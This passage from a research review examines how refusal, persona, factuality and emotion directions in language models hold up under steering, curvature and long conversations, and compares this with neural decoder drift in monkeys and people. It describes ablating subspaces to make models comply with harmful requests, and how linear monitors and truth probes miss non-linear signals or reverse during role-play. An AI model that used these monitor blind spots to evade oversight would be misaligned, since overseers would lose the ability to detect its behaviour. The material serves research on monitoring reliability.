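In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) used a contrast closer to prompted behaviour. They kept each request the same but instructed the model either to comply with the user or to follow safety policies strictly. The model had to begin its answer with REFUSE or COMPLY. The requests fell into five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive and against policy.

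For each category, they fitted a small subspace to the differences between the two instructions. They ablated that subspace and measured the change in the log-odds of REFUSE over COMPLY, both for that category and for the other four. A change of 5 multiplies or divides the odds by about 150. The table shows the average size of the change at one late layer of Gemma-2-9B.

| Directions ablated | Change in the same category | Change in the other categories |
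|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Control over the target category levels off at two directions, while the side effects keep growing as more are added. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a single direction is too few. But they subtracted the mean difference before extracting directions, as PCA does, so their first direction is not the mean difference that Arditi and colleagues found sufficient.

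Sharma and colleagues measured how much two categories share by calculating the overlap between their subspaces. The overlap is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between the subspaces, and ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5. After the researchers removed two directions that closely tracked the choice between REFUSE and COMPLY, the average overlap between categories was still 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 0.0005 for random planes.

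The overlap predicts side effects poorly. Its correlation with their size was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B, so it explains less than a fifth of the variation even in Llama-3-8B. One reason may be that the ablation experiments used the original subspaces, which still contained the directions for the decision to refuse or comply. Ablating any category's subspace would then weaken that decision for every category.

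The side effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected decisions about sexual and harmful requests, but ablating either of those subspaces had little effect on decisions about deceptive requests. Overlap can't explain this asymmetry, because two subspaces overlap each other equally. Sharma and colleagues propose that a category has wider effects if its subspace lies close to the decision directions. Their results for models with 24 to 70 billion parameters partly contradict this, since subspaces further from the decision directions had larger effects in some cases.

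A developer who weakened one kind of refusal could therefore unintentionally weaken others, and would have to measure these side effects directly. The main experiments compare kinds of refusal, so they give less reason to expect such side effects between unrelated behaviours.

### Twenty or thirty directions for one persona

*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* reports much higher counts. The researchers tested six personas, using 350 mathematics problems with and without the persona instruction. They repeatedly trained a linear classifier to tell the two conditions apart and removed its direction from the activations, until a new classifier did no better than chance. At layer 20, this took 18 to 23 rounds in Llama-3-8B and 26 to 36 in Qwen2.5-7B.

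They used the resulting subspace to strengthen or weaken a persona that the prompt had already set up. They split each activation into a part inside the subspace, h_persona, and a part outside it, h_content, and then rescaled the first:

h ← h_content + β h_persona

β multiplies the persona part of the activation, so 0 removes it, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this scaling makes a larger change when the persona is already strong. In Llama-3-8B, scaling could lower the score for an emoji-using persona by 54% or raise it by 71%, compared with 17% and 30% for steering with a difference of averages.

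One of the six personas was "an assistant that refuses to answer", which supplies the contrast missing from Wang and colleagues' experiment. In Llama-3-8B, the 22-dimensional subspace for this persona could lower the refusal score by only 4% and raise it by only 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. A single direction, computed as a difference of averages, lowered the score by 22%. These results support Wang and colleagues' finding that refusal on command is hard to control, but also suggest that having too few directions isn't the main obstacle.

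A persona can also be detectable in many more directions than are needed to produce most of its effect. Llama-3-8B used an average of 9.5 emojis per reply when the researchers changed only the first direction, and 13.5 when they changed the full set. The number of directions they had to suppress to make the model comply with harmful requests varied with the subject. A few were often enough for fraud or cybercrime, while physical harm or harassment usually took more.

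Even the full set did not contain everything about a persona. After the researchers removed it from Llama-3-8B's activations, linear classifiers detected the personas 49% to 55% of the time, close to chance (50%), but non-linear classifiers still detected them 63% to 79% of the time. A monitor that uses only linear readings would miss this remaining information, as would any count of directions based on those readings.

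### Steering along a curve

Non-linear classifiers can succeed where linear ones fail if the activations lie on a curved surface. Curvature also affects steering, because a straight line between two points on a curve passes through activations that the model may never produce by itself. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the circle formed by the days of the week.

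Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer-28 activations over all the questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points on a path from one day's average to another's. The path either followed the curve or went straight between the two.

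Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and we steer an activation from Monday to Thursday. Halfway along the curve, the activation is between Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.45 from each. Halfway along the straight line, it is near the centre of the circle, 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, and 1.22 from Saturday, the furthest day. There it is not close to any day and hardly distinguishes one from another.

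The model's outputs followed the same pattern. Steering along the curve changed the most likely answer from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues also added up, over each whole path, how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without steering. For days of the week, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across this task and similar ones with months, letters and ages, the total was lower along the curve by an average factor of 2.8.

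Part of this advantage is built in, because the curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where we would expect the model to answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". Wurgaft and colleagues therefore ran the test in reverse. They started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the fitted curve. The activations they found lay closer to the curve than the straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42.

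Layer 28 is also near the end of the 32-layer network, so the curve may mostly reflect the answer the model is about to give. A path that works smoothly at one layer may not work smoothly at another. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim found that the days behave like separate states at an early layer of the same model.

In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues used a structure that the model could learn only from the prompt. They placed arbitrary words on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long sequence of words produced by moving at random between neighbours. The average activations for the 25 positions formed a curved sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the model's predictions only horizontally on the grid, and steering along the other shifted them only vertically. Steering in a straight line again made the predictions jump. At least in this case, a prompt set up a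 two-dimensional representation that researchers could steer one dimension at a time, but only by following its curvature.

### Curves for what a model infers from its prompt

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a quantity that a model infers gradually. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution the list came from. Sarfati and colleagues call the model's internal estimate of this distribution a belief. The activations traced a curve when they varied the mean from 300 to 700, and another curve, at roughly right angles to the first, when they varied the standard deviation instead.

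They then tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Adding half the difference between the averages for 300 and 700 moved the mean to 500 but also made the distribution much wider. Following the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. A distribution can have the right mean but the wrong standard deviation. For example, an equal blend of the distributions centred on 300 and 700 has a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of about 224.

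A wide distribution can also arise naturally. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the source of the numbers from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through a list, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions first became much more spread out and took about 300 more tokens to narrow again. The model therefore leaves the curve without intervention when the evidence changes, so a monitor that treated every departure as a sign of tampering would raise false alarms.

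### What curvature means for a linear monitor

A linear monitor can still detect a single known state on a curve. On the circle of days, a direction that points from the centre to Monday gives a reading of 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Monday from every other day. But the same reading can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, and it changes little near its peak. Moving 10° away from Monday lowers it by only 0.015, while a 10° move a quarter of the way around the circle changes it by 0.17. A second reading, along a direction at right angles to the first, solves both problems, so the monitor needs as many readings as the curve's embedding dimension, which is two here.

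When a behaviour varies by degree, a single direction can rank the degrees wrongly if activations follow a long enough curve. Suppose activations move along a circular arc as a persona becomes more hostile, and a developer measures hostility along the direction from the mildest example to the most hostile one. If the arc is less than half a circle, the reading rises all the way along it, though unevenly. If the arc is longer, the reading peaks before the end, so the most hostile replies score lower than slightly milder ones.

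A direction fitted to one part of a curve can also fail on another part. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe at the earliest layer to tell lists with a mean of 300 from lists with a mean of 350. It became less accurate as it was tested on pairs with higher and higher means. A set of probes trained across the whole range identified the mean with 87% accuracy at that layer and 99% at layer 15. Linear probes could therefore recover the mean throughout the range, but no single direction worked across all of it. Similarly, a probe trained to separate mild from moderate flattery might not separate moderate from extreme flattery.

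How much this matters for values and personas depends on whether their representations also curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports curved representations for many concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature. Wurgaft and colleagues chose concepts with a known order and a one-word answer, and they name refusal and sycophancy as cases still to test. If personas lie on curves, activation capping could move activations off those curves, because it shifts them along a fixed direction. The refusal and persona subspaces also come from single requests, and in a longer conversation the effect of steering along a fixed direction can reverse.

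## What happens to the representation as a conversation goes on

A developer may fit a monitor to single requests but need it to work thousands of tokens into a conversation. The monitor can fail there because the model represents the information only at certain tokens, or because a direction no longer represents what it did in the single requests.

### Where in a prompt a task is represented

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tracked 14 simple tasks through prompts of up to 32 examples:

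- giving a word's antonym, a country's capital, the French for an English word, or the company behind a product
- giving the number of letters in a word
- choosing the first, middle or last of five words
- picking out the colour, or the fruit, from a list of three items
- counting the colours, or the fruits, among three items
- giving the position of the colour, or the fruit, among three items

Each example had the form "Q: true A: false". The models were Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Li and colleagues repeated the main tests on Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

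A linear classifier tests whether a token's activation identifies which of the 14 tasks is under way. Patching tests whether the activation works as a task vector, which means it can make the model carry out the task without examples. After one complete example, the classifier was almost perfect at every formatting token tested, including the "Q", the line break and the "A". But patching worked reliably only with the colon after "A", just before the answer. Activations from the other formatting tokens restored almost none of the accuracy on most tasks.

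The classifier could be relying on vocabulary, since only one of the tasks mentions countries. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test on nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary, and accuracy stayed high. These tasks differ in list and answer length, so superficial cues may still have helped. The failed patches are only moderate evidence that other tokens play no part, because each patch changed one token at one layer.

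Task vectors from the colon generally improved as the prompt included more examples, except on counting colours and counting fruits. On both of these tasks, vectors from 32-example prompts recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples in the prompt, at all three sizes of Gemma. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which one vector at one layer may not convey.

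A task vector can also stop working partway through an answer. One prompt combined three tasks, so the correct answer to "upper, Greece, artists" was "lower, Athens, artistes". The vector from the colon made the model produce the antonym but not the capital or the translation. On such mixed tasks, patching the colon's vector onto a later comma produced the correct next answer less than 0.5% of the time. Patching in the activation from the matching comma of a prompt with examples produced it 20% to 46% of the time, depending on the model, but the answers after that were almost always wrong. The model seems to form a representation of each subtask shortly before answering it. When a prompt repeated one task, or asked for an operation on a whole list, a single vector sometimes kept working for several words.

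Where a monitor should read therefore depends on what it is meant to detect. It can identify the task the context describes from almost any token after the first example. But if a user pasted in a page of translation exercises and asked for a summary, a monitor that detected "translation" there would raise a false alarm. To detect that the model is about to perform a task, the monitor should read the token just before the answer, and read again before each subtask. Ordinary prose has no fixed colon or comma to mark these points, so a developer would have to find them some other way.

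The two kinds of representation also lie in partly different subspaces. In Gemma 3 27B, Li and colleagues measured how much of the classifier's directions lay within the 20 principal components along which the transferable vectors varied most. The share was 40% to 60% for the simpler tasks and 10% to 25% for many of the list tasks.

### A factuality direction that reverses

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a direction keeps its meaning at a fixed kind of token, the "yes" or "no" that answers a question. They summarised how well their probe separated factual from non-factual answers with a margin score:

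margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q, and the sum runs over all the questions. Suppose the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the probe gives "no" a score of 2 and "yes" a score of −1. The question adds 3 to the margin. If the two scores swap, it adds −3. However, the margin can miss a change that would matter to a monitor. If both original scores fall by 4, the question still adds 3, but a monitor with its threshold at zero would now label both answers non-factual.

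In a warm-up experiment with Gemma 3 27B, Lampinen and colleagues fitted the probe to questions with no earlier conversation. They then placed new questions after a short exchange in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and the model answers two questions wrongly, for example by stating that the Earth is larger than the sun. By the end of this exchange the margin was negative. An "ethics" direction reversed in the same way.

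This first probe may have detected the answer the model was expected to give rather than the factual one. For their main experiments, Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data and labelled answers by whether they were actually true. The resulting direction separated factual from non-factual answers with or without an opposite-day prompt.

They tested this sturdier direction on two conversations written in advance, which they replayed to Gemma as though it had produced the replies itself. One was a published conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about each conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed too:

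| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 0% means the model had reversed its position on chakras rather than become unsure. A factuality monitor would have failed when it was needed, because the probe now tended to score false answers as more factual than true ones. Checking the probe on general questions wouldn't have revealed the problem. The consciousness results are harder to interpret, because the scoring assumes that the model has no experiences.

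When Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma nearly the same user messages and let it write its own replies, the representations changed in a similar way, so the reversal didn't depend on the replies coming from another model. The effect appeared in almost every layer where the probe worked at all, starting about a third of the way through the network.

The part the model plays in the conversation seems to matter more than the topic. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science fiction had much less effect. The margin hardly moved after a story attributed to Gemma about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved only a little more after a story about a language model becoming conscious. Lampinen and colleagues also added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation in which the model criticised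 its earlier replies, and this moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero.

Larger models changed more. Gemma 3 12B showed a weaker version of the reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change, perhaps because it uses long context less. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so Lampinen and colleagues couldn't test it further. All this evidence comes from a small number of conversations, most chosen because they were likely to change the model's answers.

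The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction at the token before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "yes". Steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to chakra questions when there was no prior conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. Steering kept its original effect in the consciousness conversation, so a successful test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee that steering will work the same way in another. The steering direction was fitted at a different token from the probe's direction, so its reversal doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction to choose an answer.

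### Did the direction change its meaning?

The probe's reversal can be interpreted in two ways. One is that the direction represents factuality at the start, but the conversation reorganises the model's activations so that factual answers on the topic move to the other end. The other is that the direction always tracked what the model would assert in its current role. In its default assistant role, the model usually asserts what is true, so the probe appears to detect truth until the model takes on another role.

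The sturdier direction kept following the truth on opposite day, when the model asserted falsehoods, so the role reading has to be refined. The direction would have to track what the character sincerely believes, since someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers. The refined reading explains several results, because a believer in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum, and someone who writes a story needn't believe it. The swings during the two-sided argument also fit changing roles more naturally than a direction whose meaning changes at every message. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play interpretation too.

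Which reading is correct determines whether a developer can repair the probe. If the direction has changed its meaning, the truth may still be readable along another direction, and probes trained on long conversations could find it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports an example for a different property, whether a request leaves out information the model needs. It measures probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes fitted to single requests scored only 0.20 to 0.55 on longer conversations in three of four models. New probes trained on those conversations scored 0.925 to 0.935. Much of that came from the position of the turn, and comparisons within the same turn gave 0.76 to 0.86. The new direction lay 57 to 81 degrees away from the subspace the single-request probes used.

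If the role reading is right, recalibrating the original direction won't turn it into a truth detector. A monitor using it could still detect when a character says something it doesn't believe, but would miss false statements that the character does believe. A developer could look for such characters by asking the model the same question in a fresh context and flagging any disagreement. That requires extra computation and a way to choose which claims to check.

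A decisive test needs questions on the conversation's topic that the character would still answer correctly, such as whether the word "chakra" comes from Sanskrit. The margin on these questions should be negative if the meaning has reversed for the whole topic, and positive if the direction tracks the role, because the character and the facts agree. The chakra questions can't separate the two readings, because the model got all of them wrong after the conversation. The consciousness questions might, if Lampinen and colleagues calculated the margin separately for the 36.4% that the model still answered correctly.

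Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separated truth from a character's views in this way, but with assigned personas rather than long conversations. For each of 15 historical personas, they wrote true and false statements that the persona would accept, and others that it would reject. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt for each persona and scored the statements with a truth probe fitted to plain text. The model adopted the identities fully, but the probe still scored falsehoods that the persona would accept close to those it would reject. The scores shifted slightly in the persona's favour for all 15.

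These results count against a simple version of the role reading, in which any role is enough to move a truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's message and Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own answers, but this doesn't seem to explain why their results differ, because placing the statements in the model's reply had no significant effect. A more promising explanation is that the replayed conversations contain many earlier replies in which the model has already asserted the claims, or similar ones, whereas a system prompt that names Darwin contains none. Running Sturgeon and colleagues' four kinds of statement through long conversations, with and without those assertions, would test both the role reading and this explanation.

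There is also some evidence that a model represents the truth at one depth and its intended answer at another. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B either to answer honestly or to lie, and fitted a separate true–false direction for each condition at every layer. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, began to separate around layer 9 and pointed in almost opposite directions near the end. Yang and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model followed its instructions, so a true statement led to "True" in one condition and "False" in the other. We would therefore expect the late reversal if those layers represent the next word.

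The agreement in early layers is more useful, because a monitor could compare readings from early and late layers to detect a lie told on instruction. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on positions along three directions across the layers. It distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie with 90% accuracy, or 77% when the system prompts were new. Comparing layers might not work for the chakras conversation, where Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal in the first layers where factuality was readable. But they applied their probe after the answer had appeared in the text, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

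A probe for correct answers can come to track something else during a conversation, even when no character is involved. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and kept it fixed while the user replied. The probe's score rose both when the model repeated a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so it tracked the answer the model settled on rather than whether that answer was correct. The pattern had some support in Llama-3-8B but didn't hold on new questions in four other models.

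### When steering restores the reading but not the behaviour

Long coding sessions test stability under more ordinary conditions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions between people and coding agents, some thousands of steps long. They copied the context at several points, added an unrelated question to each copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy after the model replied, so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

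In a comparison of 23 models on one session, the score after real work was usually lower than after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0.83 points on average, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed almost no change. The gap didn't grow steadily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already lost 0.68 points after one step, and over the 57 sessions the gap shrank slightly with time. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary, as coding agents do when the context fills up, didn't remove the gap. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on the judge. Across five judges, the average over the full set of sessions ranged from a loss of 0.17 points to a gain of 0.12.

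Ding and colleagues could test the activations of Qwen3 32B directly because its weights are public. The model had drifted in all 57 sessions, by an average of 0.47 points. They measured how far each session had moved its activations along the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. They then added 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times that distance back at layer 32 of 64 while the model replied. Stronger steering restored more of the position on the axis, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 points. The rank correlation between the two was −0.80, but with only four steering strengths, one at least that negative would arise by chance one time in six. The steering therefore probably didn't help, but it may not have made the behaviour worse.

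The axis may have little influence on this behaviour, which is mostly a matter of whether the model expresses preferences. Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers by keeping activations near the assistant end, but they tested a different behaviour and changed several later layers rather than one in the middle. Layers after the 32nd may also have undone the change, or the axis may have a different meaning after hours of coding than after a short role prompt. Ding and colleagues didn't check whether steering made the replies less fluent, which could also have lowered the score.

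Whatever the cause, a developer who steers along a direction can't use the reading on that direction to check whether the steering worked. Steering sets the reading directly, so the monitor would show a full recovery even if the behaviour hadn't changed.

A reminder in the prompt, given as an exchange of about 78 tokens, worked better and brought the score close to its maximum in nearly all the models that Ding and colleagues tested. But the exchange included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which nearly answers a question about its favourite language. They didn't measure whether the reminder also moved the activations along the axis.

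### Following emotions through a story

Some readings seem to stay accurate while the context changes. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they asked it to rate the story so far from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. In separate runs without these questions, they recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from these activations.

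The probes' typical error at layer 9 was 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1, for stories they hadn't been trained on. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the main character falls into a hole, and it rises again after he rescues the creatures trapped there. A single set of probes could follow such changes, so the directions for emotions kept roughly the same meaning from sentence to sentence. The probes did almost as well on unrelated concepts, with an error of 0.11, so their success doesn't depend on emotions having a special geometry.

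*Meandering on Manifolds*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own study, describes each story as a path along a curved surface of emotions. Distances between emotions on this surface correlated at 0.92 with distances calculated from the model's ratings, although six emotions give only 15 pairs. The surface looks two-dimensional in the illustrations because Bigelow and colleagues used UMAP, which reduces data to however many dimensions the user chooses, so the illustrations don't show how many dimensions the model uses.

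Steering changed the ratings, but raising a story's sadness rating also raised its anger rating. These side effects were larger between emotions that lay close together on the surface. When Bigelow and colleagues steered along a probe's direction at a single layer, it had little effect because later layers corrected the change. It worked only when they steered seven layers at once, whereas steering along the difference between two average activations worked at a single layer. Similar correction might explain why steering Qwen3 32B at layer 32 didn't restore its assistant manner.

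The stories also differ from the conversations in which the factuality direction reversed. Llama was reading about what happened to someone else, and the text neither gave it a role nor attributed claims to it. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found that stories hardly affected factuality. Directions for what a text describes may therefore be more stable than directions for what the model itself would assert. Researchers could test this directly by applying the emotion probes to a long role-play in which the model's own character becomes happier or angrier, and checking whether the error grows from turn to turn.

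## Whether brain activity keeps the same subspace over months and years

Neuroscientists had to deal with readouts that go out of date before language model researchers did. A brain–computer interface relies on a decoder, a fitted formula that converts the activity of recorded neurons into, for example, the velocity of a cursor. A decoder that works today often fails weeks later, even though the user is still trying to make the same movements. One cause is that implanted electrodes shift slightly and pick up different neurons. Neuroscientists have therefore asked whether a stable pattern of brain activity persists even as the recordings change.

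### Two years of the same reaches

*Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2020) analysed recordings from six monkeys that moved a handle from a central point to one of up to eight targets. Electrodes recorded about a hundred neurons at a time in the motor cortex, in the premotor cortex (which is active while an animal plans a movement) or in an area that senses the arm's position. The recordings spanned about 20 to 750 days, depending on the monkey. The movements hardly changed, but the activity on many electrodes did, largely because the electrodes were recording different neurons.

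To compare two days, A and B, Gallego and colleagues realigned the recordings in five steps:

1. They put each day's firing rates into a table with one row per electrode and one column per moment. They sorted the reaches by target, so that a given column always held the same moment of a reach to the same target on both days.
2. They ran PCA on each day separately. For the motor cortex they kept ten components, which turned each table into ten time courses, L_A and L_B.
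3. They rewrote each day's ten time courses as ten uncorrelated ones of equal size, using the factorisations L_Aᵀ = Q_A R_A and L_Bᵀ = Q_B R_B.
4. They applied singular value decomposition to the ten-by-ten matrix that compares the two days, Q_AᵀQ_B = U S Vᵀ. This finds the weighted sum of day A's time courses and the weighted sum of day B's that correlate most strongly, then the best-matching pair among what is left, and so on. The numbers on the diagonal of S are these correlations, in descending order.
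5. They converted day B's activity into day A's coordinates by multiplying L_Bᵀ by R_B⁻¹V and then by the inverse of R_A⁻¹U. A decoder fitted on day A could then use the result without any change.

Steps 3 and 4 make up canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Gallego and colleagues measured similarity by averaging the four highest correlations and dividing by the same average for two halves of a single day. In the motor cortex of one monkey, the similarity between days was 0.93 with alignment and 0.38 without it. The measure leaves out the six dimensions that match least well, so it doesn't show that all ten are stable.

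Alignment also let a decoder fitted on one day predict hand velocity on another almost as well as a decoder fitted on that second day, even after two years. In an example from the premotor cortex, a classifier predicted which of eight targets a monkey was about to reach for. It was right 73% of the time when trained and tested on the same day. On a different day, it was right 54% of the time with alignment and 23% without it, compared with 12.5% for guessing. However, sorting the reaches in step 1 requires knowing the target of every reach in the later session. The 54% therefore measures how well the two sessions match, and a decoder that had to predict unknown targets might do worse.

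CCA can't make just any two recordings match. When Gallego and colleagues non-linearly distorted one day's time courses, the correlations fell. They also fell in simulated recordings that kept only each neuron's preference for direction and speed of movement.

### The same method in people and across animals

Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, applied the method to two people with paralysis who imagined moving an arm towards targets on a screen. One took part on 143 days in a span of 1,106, and the other on 73 days in a span of 871. The electrodes were in parietal areas, which are less directly involved in producing movement than the motor cortex. The table gives the average accuracy of classifiers trained on one day and tested on another.

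| Brain area | Targets | Guessing | Without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior intraparietal area | 4 | 25% | 35.4% | 51.2% |
| Brodmann area 5 | 4 | 25% | 34.6% | 63.7% |
| Junction of the postcentral and intraparietal sulci | 8 | 12.5% | 25.5% | 45.8% |

With realignment, accuracy hardly depended on how many days separated training and testing. Using PCA without CCA was no more accurate than using the raw recordings, so the improvement came from aligning one day's activity with the other's, not from reducing it to ten dimensions. Bashford and colleagues note that their procedure needs all the past and future data, which a working interface wouldn't have.

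In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) used CCA to align recordings from different animals. Across 126 pairs of sessions from three monkeys, the aligned activity was nearly as similar between two monkeys as between two sets of trials from one monkey. A decoder fitted to one monkey's motor cortex activity could predict another's hand movements after alignment, but did poorly without it. The match was weaker in mice, whose movements varied more.

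Similar behaviour alone doesn't guarantee matching activity. Safaie and colleagues trained pairs of artificial neural networks to produce nearly the same output from different internal activity, and CCA aligned these pairs less well. The researchers suggest that activity matches across brains of the same species because those brains develop under similar constraints.

### What a successful alignment proves

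Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) aligns activity from two different monkeys almost as well as it aligns activity from one monkey on two days. Two monkeys have no neurons in common, so they can't share a subspace, meaning a fixed set of directions across particular neurons. A successful alignment between days therefore shows only that the activity traces out the same shape on both days once the experimenter has fitted a linear transformation from one to the other, not that the monkey's brain kept the same subspace.

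Suppose that two components carry x and y on day A, and 2y and x + y on day B. CCA gives two perfect correlations, because halving the first component of day B recovers y, and subtracting that from the second recovers x. But an unchanged decoder that read x from the first component on day A would output 2y on day B. Gallego and colleagues acknowledge that CCA would remove a real linear change in the brain's activity along with the changes caused by the electrodes.

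Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, used a simulation to show that canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can't distinguish a brain whose neurons keep their roles from one whose neurons gradually exchange them. They trained artificial networks of 250 units to produce five fixed outputs, and made a series of seven networks whose connections changed gradually while the outputs stayed the same. The activity of single units became less similar along the series. After alignment with CCA, however, activity looked stable both in this series and in a control series whose connections only fluctuated around one setting.

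### Parietal neurons that change their roles

Experimenters can settle this by following the same neurons from day to day. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, analysed recordings from mice running through a virtual maze they had already learned. A microscope tracked calcium signals from individual neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, so changes couldn't be due to an electrode picking up different neurons. An earlier analysis of the same recordings had found what neuroscientists call representational drift: 60% of the neurons tuned to a particular place in the maze changed their tuning within two weeks, and 80% within 30 days.

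On any one day, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity estimated the mouse's position in the 4.5-metre maze with an average error of 47 cm, compared with about 150 cm by chance. Weights fitted on one day were less accurate the further away the test day was. But when Rule and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to data from all the days, it did only slightly worse than weights fitted separately for each day. These data covered 7 to 15 days per mouse and 101 to 146 neurons.

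A fixed readout can keep giving the same output as neural activity drifts, if the drift is in directions that don't affect the readout. Suppose a readout adds the activity of two neurons. If their activities are 3 and 2 on Monday and 1 and 4 on Friday, the readout is 5 on both days. More generally, a readout with weights M gives Mᵀz for activity z, so a change Δz has no effect if MᵀΔz = 0. The changes that satisfy this equation form the readout's null space.

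With 100 neurons and a single readout, the null space has 99 dimensions, so drift in a random direction would have, on average, 99% of its squared length there. Finding that most drift doesn't affect a readout is therefore not evidence that the brain protects the readout. The remaining 1% can also accumulate over many days.

Rule and colleagues measured how closely the drift aligned with the directions that encode position. Their score is 0 for random drift and 1 for drift entirely along the strongest coding direction. It averaged 0.15, while random drift would exceed about 0.07 only one time in twenty. The drift therefore overlapped with the coding directions more than chance would predict, and was not confined to the null space. It aligned more closely, at 0.36, with the directions along which activity varies from trial to trial within a single day. These scores can't be converted into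 a percentage of drift that is harmless. But using one set of weights for all days reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that over a week or two most of the drift did little damage to a well-chosen readout.

That readout also did better than it would have if the drift were random. For three of the four mice, Rule and colleagues reproduced its performance in a simulation by restricting drift to between 14 and 26 dimensions, about a fifth of the total. Small changes to the weights, about 12% to 25% per session, were enough to make up the remaining loss in performance and match decoders fitted separately to each day. A simple rule that adjusted the weights after every error changed them by about 10% a day and did about as well as the single set of weights fitted to all the days.

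These results separate several kinds of stability that an experimenter could mean:

| Readout | What it needs from later sessions | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on the first day and left unchanged | Nothing | Those directions keep their meaning |
| One set of weights fitted to all days together | Labelled data from every day | Some directions keep their meaning, but only later data reveal which |
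| Adjusted a little each day | A signal of its errors | The meaning changes slowly enough to track |
| Applied after CCA | Recordings of matched behaviour | The activity has the same shape after a linear transformation |

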